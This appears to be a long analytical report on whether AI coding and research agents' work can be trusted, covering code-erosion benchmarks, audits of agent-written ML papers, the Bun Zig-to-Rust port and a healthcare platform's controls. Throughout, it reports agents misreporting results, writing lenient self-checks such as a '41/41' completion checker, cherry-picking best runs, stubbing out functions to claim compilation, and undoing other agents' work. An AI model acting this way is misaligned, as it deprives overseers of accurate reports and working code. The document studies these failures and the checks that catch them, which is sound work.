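The code itself declines more clearly over longer sequences. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems with three to eight stages each. The agent starts with an empty folder and chooses its own design. At each later stage, it receives a new description and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a program that searches Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that builds Python-specific rules into the first version has to rewrite them.

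None of the 15 agents completed a problem. The best, running GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% excluding tests carried over from earlier stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity collects in a few tangled functions. They give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of separate paths through a function, which increases with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones total 120, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63.

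Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, repeating nearly identical code for each of seven options. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 public Python projects, where it rose in 53% of the histories. Comparing levels is more useful than comparing growth, because each agent stage added a whole set of features, while each step in the human histories was a single saved change, which may be much smaller.

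Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid specific bad habits cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the work cost more. With most models, the instructions made the code cleaner at the start, but it then deteriorated at about the same rate as without them.

*Agentic Software* (2026) reports a similar drop in correctness on EvoClaw, another benchmark of continuous development. Success fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when the 12 models tested had to build on earlier changes.

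These benchmarks exclude the people who would normally step in. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied real projects, using a Cursor settings file in a project's public code as a sign that the project had adopted the tool. They matched 806 such projects, most of which had added the file between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects without one, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months, as in the study of the company that doubled its output.

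In the first month, the Cursor projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code. Both gains had disappeared after two months, but the decline in quality lasted. SonarQube, which examines code without running it, gave 30% more warnings about likely bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain. A score for how hard the code is to understand rose 42%.

Much of this increase came from having more code. With codebase size held constant, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects. So Cursor mostly led people to produce ordinary problems faster, with some extra complexity. Warnings also include false alarms, so 30% more warnings does not mean 30% more defects.

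The reason the speed gain disappeared is less clear. The researchers' models suggest that growing complexity slows later work, but they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings file, which fits this explanation. But the file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and 382 of the projects may also have used other AI tools.

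Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's productivity gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature codebases, though they say none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this. At the company with the mandate, gains were concentrated in newer repositories, which fits the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, a project loses some of the benefit as it ages, but ageing cannot explain a gain that vanished within two months.

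### Why a long run is harder to check

Overtrust also depends on the developer who reviews the agent's work, and there are several reasons to expect that developer to catch a smaller share of defects as the agent works longer between checks.

Defects may add up partly because an agent's report does not grow with its work. The median stage in the FeatureArc projects changed 426 lines of code, and the median whole feature changed 1,453. If the agent writes a ten-line report in both cases, each line covers about 43 lines of code after one stage and 145 after the whole feature. This is an argument rather than a finding, because agents may write longer reports for longer jobs, though longer reports are also more tiring to read.

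Approvals add to the problem because a developer who has accepted one stage usually looks only at what changed in the next. Each approval therefore removes a chance to find an earlier defect. Wang and colleagues' results support part of this. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 25.3% failed when the researchers tested the whole feature, so a developer who tried only the newest part would have accepted a broken feature in about a quarter of those cases. About half of the runs that never recovered had already failed at the first stage, so an early check is probably worth more than a later one of the same quality. People may be tempted to skip the early check because the agent has done so little by then.

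The developer probably also understands less of the code after a longer run, though the experiment with students did not vary the length of the work.

Finally, agents may take earlier reports as fact, so a false "done" in the notes one agent leaves for the next could mislead later agents as well as the person who read it. Something similar happens within a single session when the conversation becomes too long for the model to process. The tool replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the agent continues from that. In the FeatureArc runs, pass rates for stages with and without compaction differed by only five or six points. Continuing from a summary may therefore do little harm in general, but the comparison did not check whether the summaries were accurate. Defects can also spread without false notes. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents started each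 task in a new session with no notes and still did worse with their own code.

Agentic sycophancy could also grow the longer an agent works on a delegated task. After hours of approving messages from the user, an agent has a longer record of success to stay consistent with, and admitting an early mistake would mean undoing more work. The FeatureArc runs offer weak evidence for this. When an agent's final tests failed, it usually called the failure unrelated to its changes or said it predated them (321 of 367 cases), but it had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 cases. However, the user in these runs never commented on earlier stages, so the agent had little approval to win or lose, and carelessness could produce the same behavior.

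The other available figures don't measure this either. The steady pass rate in error-free runs suggests that length alone doesn't lower the quality of the work, but it doesn't show whether agents keep reporting honestly. The rise in misreporting that Tang and colleagues found was over calendar months, not within sessions. A direct test would introduce the same defect early in some sessions and late in others that are otherwise identical, then compare how often the agent discloses it.

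### Whether better models remove the problem

Better models should make fewer errors, but developers may respond by delegating more. In the model above, halving d from 2% to 1% while doubling the run from 50 steps to 100 only raises the chance of a defect-free result from 36% to 37%.

Models can complete much longer tasks than before, which is a good reason for optimism. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A developer who delegates a task of that length is therefore accepting a 50% chance of failure. If failures occurred at a constant rate over time, a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete a one-hour task about 93% of the time and would need tasks shorter than 45 minutes to reach 95%. METR scores the results, so it knows which attempts failed, but the developer may have only the agent's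 report.

Newer models have not always been better at extending their own code. In the SlopCodeBench results, the share of stages with no failed tests rose from 9.7% with GPT 5.2 Codex to 14.8% with GPT 5.5, and average erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Across Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, that share went from 9.2% to 9.7% to 8.2%, while erosion rose slightly.

The FeatureArc results, which include newer models, suggest that agents have improved mostly by making fewer errors (a much lower d), while the share of errors they catch themselves has barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly three times as many features as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model tested, but it failed to notice 95.2% of its earlier errors, compared with 96.6% for DeepSeek.

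*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested whether better models change the outcome of real work. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real programming problems. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

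The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a confidence interval of −1.4 to +4.3 points. Hua also compared the weeks before and after five model upgrades in 2026 for developers who switched to the new model. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points, and the interval again included zero.

These results are weak evidence about hidden defects. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median pull request was merged in under half an hour. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer accepted the work, and developers who accepted everything would have the same merge rate with a good model as with a bad one. The rate also had little room to rise, since developers who switched models were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests.

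Automated checks are somewhat better evidence because they do not depend on the developer's trust. Among pull requests that ran them, the share with at least one failure changed by 0.3 points after the upgrades, with an interval from 1.4 lower to 2.0 higher. Of the 5,878 merged pull requests from the Fable 5 users, 17 were reverted, which is too few to compare. Neither measure counts unnoticed defects.

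Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do, so the extra ability goes unused. That fits the FeatureArc results, where the strongest models pulled ahead on work that most agents failed. Hua also found no sign that developers gave the new models harder work. Their pull request descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and announced new features about as often. So delegation length did not visibly grow in the week after an upgrade, though habits may take longer to change.

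## Machine-learning experiments run by agents

Researchers also hand machine-learning experiments to coding agents. In a typical experiment, a model learns from a training set and then answers questions about a separate test set. Its accuracy, the share of test items it gets right, estimates how well it would do on new cases. An agent can write the code, train the model, measure the accuracy and write up the result.

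Mistakes in these experiments are harder to notice than mistakes in ordinary software. A broken web page often shows an error, but a broken experiment still returns a number, and an accuracy of 83% looks equally plausible whether the code is right or wrong. Nobody can check that number against the correct answer, because the experiment is run to find it. Wang and colleagues used hidden tests to see which stages of a feature had failed, but a new experiment has no such tests.

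### Test data in the training set

Suppose a published method has an accuracy of 80% on a test set of 10,000 items. A researcher asks an agent to improve on it. The agent's method is no better, but the agent adds training examples from a second file, which happens to contain 1,500 of the test items. The model memorises these and gets them all right.

| Test items | Number | Accuracy | Correct answers |
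|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training set | 1,500 | 100% | 1,500 |
| Not in the training set | 8,500 | 80% | 6,800 |
| All | 10,000 | 83% | 8,300 |

The agent reports 83%, a gain of three points. A careful researcher might ask whether chance could explain the gain. The standard error, which is the typical variation in accuracy due to the choice of test items, is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 10,000), or about 0.38 points. Three points is about eight standard errors, and chance would produce a gain that large less than once in a trillion experiments.

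So the false gain passes the significance test, which shows only that another test set of the same kind, with the same leak, would give a similar score. With four times as many items and the same share of leaked ones, the false gain would be 16 standard errors.

Running the code again also gives 83%, but a developer can find the leak by searching the training set for test items. Removing any matches from the test set and scoring the rest gives 80%. The search should also cover near-copies, because a resized image or a lightly reworded sentence can leak an answer.

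Retraining the published method on the same data would also bring its score to about 83%. The false gain would disappear, although both scores would still be too high.

### Other bugs that still return a number

Besides the training and test sets, researchers usually set aside a validation set for choosing a model's settings. If an agent reports the validation score as the test score, the number will tend to be too high because the agent picked settings that did well on the validation set.

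A similar mistake involves checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the code loads an old checkpoint, the score is for a different model and may be too high or too low. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose checkpoint file contained a web page instead of a model, so the full program failed and anyone who ran it would have found the problem. If the program had loaded an older checkpoint without warning, it would have returned a score instead of failing.

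Agents can also write code that carries on when the data is missing:

```
try:
    data = load("reviews.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    data = make_sample_data(10000)
```

An agent training a classifier on reviews may write code that substitutes invented data when it can't find the review file. This is useful while the agent tests the rest of the program, but if the code remains in the final version and the file is in the wrong folder, the experiment runs on the invented data. With purely random data, accuracy would drop to the level of guessing, and somebody would probably notice. Sample data with a simple pattern could give 90% accuracy, which wouldn't show how well the classifier works on real reviews.

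A weak baseline causes a different error. The baseline is the existing method that the new one has to beat. Suppose it reaches 80% when properly set up, but the agent's version reaches only 76%. A new method that reaches 79% then appears to be three points better when it is one point worse. Rechecking the new method won't reveal the error, because its 79% is correct.

### Reporting the best of many runs

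Results also differ between runs of the same code, partly because training starts from random values. This noise can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at a set of real programming problems. An agent's score on one pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass they picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make models least random.

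If an agent makes ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and reports only the best, the reported result will be about 2.3 points above the average, even if the code is correct and the run really produced that number. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

Keeping the best run is often sensible if the aim is to use its output. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few runs were enough for that, provided someone first checked that each had followed the rules, but that ranking two methods took tens of runs. The study also scored the agents' work on a later year of data and found that results on the year used for tuning had overstated the gains.

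Agents sometimes identify selective reporting as a problem. In a test described in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), Claude declined to lead with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had still taken those looks, and with 30 independent looks and no real effect, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold is about 79% (1 − 0.95^30). Whether agents reported selectively depended on the model and the setting.

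In Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), other agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. When Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 119 agent runs on 12 research tasks, such as improving a language model or speeding up its training. When checked against the logged results, only 16% to 29% of the agents' claimed improvements were real. If an agent builds its next experiments on a false gain, the error could spread through later work, much as early coding errors did in the FeatureArc runs.

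### Audits of automated research

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit. Scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers against conditions the scientists had approved. No paper met every condition, and 114 (84%) failed the integrity check.

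| Problem | Papers affected, of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The code contains typed-in results presented as computed | 2 |

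In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two sizes, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launch program instead of the plan, so the checker reported "41/41" runs complete when four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they read by hand.

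The 84% failure rate is strict, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. GPT-6 Astra was also both the judge and the highest-scoring model tested. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so the ranking seems more reliable than the failure rate.

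Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers to the agents' files by hand. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong place and six had no source in the files. One paper gave the baseline's score as the new method's. Another presented the result of a single run as the average of three, and a third reported a program's running time of 1.57 seconds as a measure of quantum computing cost. These errors resemble the "deployed and healthy" report, which gave a real result from the wrong version of the software.

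Shen and colleagues audited 96 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on leading AI models. They found at least one mismatch between report and code in 28 projects (29%), including seven cases of leakage and one of typed-in results. Three of them confirmed each problem in the code themselves. The audit found no invented datasets, but it had already excluded 79 projects with unavailable data or model files, where code that falls back on sample data would be most likely to run.

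Audits from 2025 found more outright fabrication than newer ones. Beel and colleagues found made-up numerical results in papers by the AI Scientist, an early automated research system, and the MLR-Bench study reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of them verified. The newer audits found very few typed-in results. Better models may explain the difference, but the newer audits also used different definitions and tasks.

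Evidence on whether agents can reproduce published work is mixed. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents could not reproduce code from language-model research. Nadgir and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents reproduce published studies far better than they did two years earlier.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

The most closely examined case involved few silent bugs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished conference papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Each run had six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' paper as if for the conference.

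The agents did all the research engineering. They searched the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from dealing with one fault in the program that ran the agents, people intervened only to extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Both authors still rejected the results, scoring them two and one out of six.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be adjusted along separate traits by changing the model's internal weights. The reviewer, David Africa, found these faults:

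- The agent had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason, and the findings did not extend to ten.
- Its training texts were few, and it had written or generated them itself.
- Its main measure counted words typical of a trait after training the model on text full of such words, so the measure may have been circular.

The other question was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. Its proposed detector scored 0.76 on those but 0.60 on real changes, and guessing would score 0.5. The agent wrote its own version of a rival method although the original code was public. Nguyen also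 thought that the proposed detector largely copied earlier work, and he could not tell which version of the detector the agent had used because the paper described it in two incompatible ways.

The write-ups disclosed many of the weaknesses. Both reviewers marked the limitations as adequately covered, and Nguyen thought the agent sometimes overstated them. But the overreaching conclusion was still one of the paper's main claims, so a reader who stopped at the introduction would have been misled. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their story. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents had been told to double-check and caught every case before the final draft. One main agent also gave a rival method the same training budget as its own and dropped its headline claim when its method's advantage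 disappeared.

A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures. The evidence still covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. But the faults they listed are specific, and the agents' own automated reviews had raised many of them. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

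### Why researchers accept a wrong number

The first reason is that a wrong number often matches what the researcher hoped for. Suppose 100 experiments test changes that have no effect, and 20 of the experiments contain a bug. Ten of the bugs add three points to the score and ten subtract three, so the errors cancel out. A researcher who looks for mistakes only after a disappointing result will fix the ten that lowered the score. The ten that raised it remain and look like real improvements, and the average result is now 0.3 points too high.

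Rerunning an experiment can also take a lot of computing time. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used about seven hours of graphics-processor time on each repeat of a test, so ten repeats would take 70 hours. By the earlier rule, a check that long is worthwhile only if a wrong result would be fairly likely or do a lot of damage. Rerunning the same code would miss the leak in the worked example, but a search for duplicates would find it with almost no computing time.

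The agent usually writes the analysis as well as the experiment. If a run is faulty, the tables, charts and text still agree with one another because they all come from that run, and readers can easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that many readers of an agent's report never see the code or the logs. Having a second agent check the work helps only if it makes different mistakes, and *CrossAudit* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data may share blind spots.

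### Checks that find silent bugs

No single check covers everything.

| Check | Finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the correct answers and run again | Leaked test items, scoring code that reads the answers | Weak baselines, selected runs |
| Known-answer test | Placeholder data, broken baselines, faulty scoring | Leaks |
| Fresh runs of the same code | Results selected from many runs | Any bug in the code |
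| Rewrite by someone who has not seen the code | Most coding bugs | Faults in the data or the design |
| Raw logs | Missing runs, wrong checkpoints, numbers from the wrong run | Anything the program did not record |

Randomly shuffling the correct answers among items leaves no pattern to learn, so with ten equally common answers, accuracy should fall to about 10%. In the leakage example, the model would memorise the 1,500 leaked items and guess 850 of the others correctly, scoring 23.5%. The test detects the leak only if the training and test copies of each leaked item receive the same shuffled answer. If the researcher shuffles only the training set, the model memorises wrong answers for the leaked items, the score falls to about 10%, and the experiment appears free of leakage.

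A known-answer test runs the program on a case whose result is known. An agent's version of a published baseline should score close to the published result, and a method compared with itself should show no gain beyond noise. To check whether the program substitutes sample data when it can't find the real data, the researcher can rename the data file and run the program, which should stop with an error.

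Rerunning an agent's code can reproduce the reported numbers without revealing that the report misdescribes the code. Shen and colleagues could reproduce the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of them the code did not do what the report described. In one, the agent credited a gain to a technique that the code did not use. An automated audit found seven of the eight by comparing the code with the report.

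When raw logs are available, it is useful to check which run produced a reported number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching the files for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files. Their program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. It confirmed 85 numbers, of which people judged 78 correct. Most of the numbers it could not confirm were also correct, so a failed match is a reason to check the number, not proof of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

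Agents can help with this reading. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used separate audit agents to prevent leakage and detect prohibited downloads. They were not fully reliable, and in one case they recovered inflated scores only seven times out of nine.

None of these checks would have saved the two rejected papers. Their main faults were in the choice of data and the reasoning, and finding those faults required someone who knew the field.

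### People make these errors too

Researchers were making all of these mistakes long before agents existed. In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan documented data leakage in 17 scientific fields. In 2016, Nuijten and colleagues reported checking about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and finding at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* also cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies whose code would run were fully reproduced.

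The audits of agents also lack a human comparison. Lee and colleagues did not run the same integrity check on human-written papers, and a typical published paper might well fail it, if only because its authors did not keep complete logs. Shi and colleagues note that an agent's log records every command and result, while a human project usually leaves only a paper. A researcher willing to read the logs can therefore check an agent's experiment more thoroughly than most colleagues' work.

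A researcher who receives experiment code from an agent may not know that some lines invent sample data, whereas someone who wrote those lines may remember adding them. Comprehension audits would test for this kind of gap. Agents also make it easier to run more experiments. If 7% of experiments contain a leak regardless of who writes them, which is roughly the rate in the AutoSOTA projects, a researcher who runs five a month will get a leak about every three months. One whose agents run 50 a month will get three or four every month, each producing a number that looks like a valid result.

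## Two projects where reading all the code was not an option: Bun and a healthcare platform

A patient researcher can read an agent's experiment code and logs, but in two software projects from 2026, the supervisor could not realistically read everything and needed some other reason to believe that the work was right. In one, agents supervised by a single experienced engineer rewrote a program of half a million lines in 11 days. In the other, an operator without formal software training used an agent to build the systems that a healthcare practice runs on.

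### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks came from memory management mistakes, such as using memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

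*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Sumner ran about 50 scripted loops that handed tasks to agents, with up to 64 agents working at once. The port added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so his account also promotes his employer's product.

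Reading the new code once at 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

### What stood in for reading

The most important substitute for reading all the code was a test suite that existed before the port. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests can run against the Zig or Rust version. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. The first automated runs of the Rust version had failures in 972 test files, and two days later 23 files had failures. Sumner merged the code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the tests had really run.

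The second substitute for reading all the code was comparison with the old program. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the original structure, so that agents and people could compare each new file with its Zig counterpart. He spent about three hours with Claude working out a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then wrote a second guide on how long each piece of memory had to stay available. Sumner read both guides himself.

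He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents were told to assume the code was wrong, and they did not see the translating agent's reasoning, so a confident explanation could not persuade them. They caught one bug in code that had compiled without errors. The new code passed a block of memory to another library to close later, but Rust would have freed the block immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

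Some agents also ran commands that undid other agents' unsaved work. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, so a report that the code compiled would have been true but little evidence that it worked. He dealt with such problems by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. When agents began to justify workarounds in long comments, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He says both habits stopped within hours.

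Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, though he does not say how much, and checked whether the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies. He also argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. If so, the port would avoid much of the comprehension loss seen in the student experiment.

### What the tests and reviewers missed

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

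```
Zig:   assert(insert_file(name) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_file(name) == expected)
```

The Zig version always runs `insert_file`. In Rust, the compiler removes the second line, including the call to `insert_file`, from the version that users receive. This broke live page reloading in some projects. The debug version still worked, so a test run on it would have passed, and a reviewer comparing the two lines would have had little reason to object.

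Another fault was easier to see because a comment in the code showed that the work was unfinished. An agent had used 64 as a placeholder for a much larger value and commented that a later phase would replace it. Nobody did, and the number of file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the reliance on tests was misplaced. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million new lines. He has a stake in the matter, since Bun used to give his foundation $60,000 a year and stopped, but the question is fair. Sumner himself counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, all of which were released despite the suite.

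Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests missed. Its protection is weaker in code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for using memory correctly. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe places. Sumner says that in July about 4% of the Rust lines were in unsafe blocks, mostly single-line calls to code in other languages. Problems also appeared outside those blocks. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of an online discussion, a user reported in May that a function presented as safe could leave a reference to memory that the program had already freed.

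Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had continuously tested the Zig version with random inputs. He says the team had told him the opposite, and no published evidence settles this. He does concede that Sumner completed a port he had not thought the technology could handle.

### The old program as a standard of correctness

An old program that works shows what should happen for a given input, which an agent's report cannot show. The supervisor runs the old and new programs on the same input and compares the results, without needing to understand either one's code. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

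| Old program | New program | What the comparison shows | Example from Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | No difference | Most ordinary behaviour |
| Right | Different | A new defect | The lower limit on file names |
| Wrong | The same | No difference, so the defect survives | A counting error copied from the Zig code |
| Wrong | Different | A difference that somebody has to judge | Memory leaks that stopped |

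The third row shows the main weakness. A faithful port copies the original's mistakes, so comparing the two versions cannot reveal them. Nor can it reveal differences on inputs that nobody tries.

The fourth row can make a good change look like a failure. One of Bun's tests gave a parser text nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory and read the text successfully, so it failed the test. Sumner does not say whether the team changed the test or the program. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claims that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass, but gives no examples. Sumner's figure of "0 tests skipped or deleted" does not cover altered tests. Some alterations would have been justified, but others could have hidden a defect, especially since the agents could read the tests they had to pass.

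Prisma, an outside company about to offer a hosting service built on Bun, made a better comparison. It had found a memory leak and a pool of database connections that stopped working after a pause. Prisma ran the same failing script on the old and new versions of Bun. In the new version, the leak was gone and the pool recovered. The evidence is narrow but strong, because Prisma chose the failures from its own experience and had not written the port.

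### From merge to release

Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, about two months before that version's stable release. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by searching the program on his own computer and finding the names of 563 Rust files.

The stable release took much longer than the port. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without one. Over the previous 18 days, open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood, an outside developer, treats these pull requests as a rough count of Claude Code's work. He argues that the $165,000 excluded the cost of automated testing and of the Anthropic staff and agents still working on the code. He suggests a total approaching $800,000, based on an imagined cost of $10,000 a day.

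Bun (2026) released version 1.4 on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, having spent some of that time on new features and some on checking. Sumner reports 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge, and about 15 proposed fixes from running the parsers on random inputs 100 billion times. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a weekly digest, counts 36 security issues fixed in the week of the merge but does not separate new flaws from old ones.

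Version 1.4 also runs 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. These tests are a more independent standard than Bun's own suite because they come from another project, although the total covers everything added since version 1.3.

The release still contained defects. In its notes for version 1.4.1, two weeks later, Bun (2026) labels at least seven of the faults it fixed as regressions from 1.4.0. In one, a program could lose the end of a download. Bun (2026) does not say whether the port caused any of them, and 1.4 changed much besides the language. A day after the 1.4.1 release, Bun (2026) fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced, so those two came from work done after 1.4.0.

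Sumner seems to have had good reason to rely on the agents. The software works for a very large number of people, and outsiders have confirmed some of the improvements. Only nineteen regressions had been noticed in the million lines by early July, though there may be more, and nobody knows how many a human team would have introduced.

### A healthcare platform and its controls

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a platform that handles scheduling, payroll, access control and backups for a healthcare practice and helps with note-taking. The researchers interviewed the platform's operator in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared what she said with six months of project records.

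She had not planned her system of controls. It grew as things went wrong, and by the time of the study a typical change went through these steps:

1. The agent reread a rulebook, the open tasks and the lessons from earlier sessions.
2. The operator described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposal.
3. The agent wrote the code, and the project's tests ran.
4. A second agent, which had not seen the conversation, reviewed the change.
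5. The operator tried it on a private copy of the platform.
6. She decided whether it went live.

File permissions and the system's design kept agents from ever reaching the live data, a firmer barrier than Jason Lemkin's typed instruction to Replit's agent. The operator also had fresh agents run wider audits, and for hard decisions she asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question separately. But the agent that built the code and the agents that reviewed it all ran on Claude, so they may have shared blind spots.

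When she confirmed a fault, she had the agent fix it and look for similar ones elsewhere. Where it made sense, she also had it add a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes", she told the researchers. To check that a test worked, she had the original failure recreated and confirmed that the test failed. Someone who cannot read a test can still do this, and it would expose a test that passes whatever the code does.

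### When the checks were wrong

Ferris and Bonilla's main finding is that the checks themselves were unreliable.

| Check | What happened | What the operator needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place | Whether a usable backup existed |
| An audit | It stopped running and raised no alarm | Whether it had run, and what it found |
| A summary report | It calculated the pass rate only from checks that returned a result | How many of all the checks had passed |
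| A monitor with automatic repair | It treated long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it | Whether the work was proceeding normally |

The third fault resembles the research agent's "41/41" completion report, which also left out work that had never started. The fourth was the most serious incident in the study because it disrupted the practice's operations. Limiting what the monitor could do without a person's approval would have reduced the damage, even if its diagnosis had been wrong.

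These are all faults in the checking system. The paper reports much less about defects in the platform. It doesn't give the number of defects or the dates the operator found them, so it can't show how long any defect stayed hidden or whether the controls caught defects early.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the controls with 84 items from three published catalogues of common security weaknesses and from US rules on protecting electronic health data. Existing checks covered 69 of them (82%). The overlap is encouraging because the operator had not consulted these references while building the checks. However, the models may have learned these public lists in training. An item also counted as covered if a relevant check existed, and, as with the backup monitors, the existence of a check does not guarantee that it worked. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or complied with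 the law, or that the workflow reduced defects.

### What told each supervisor that the work was right

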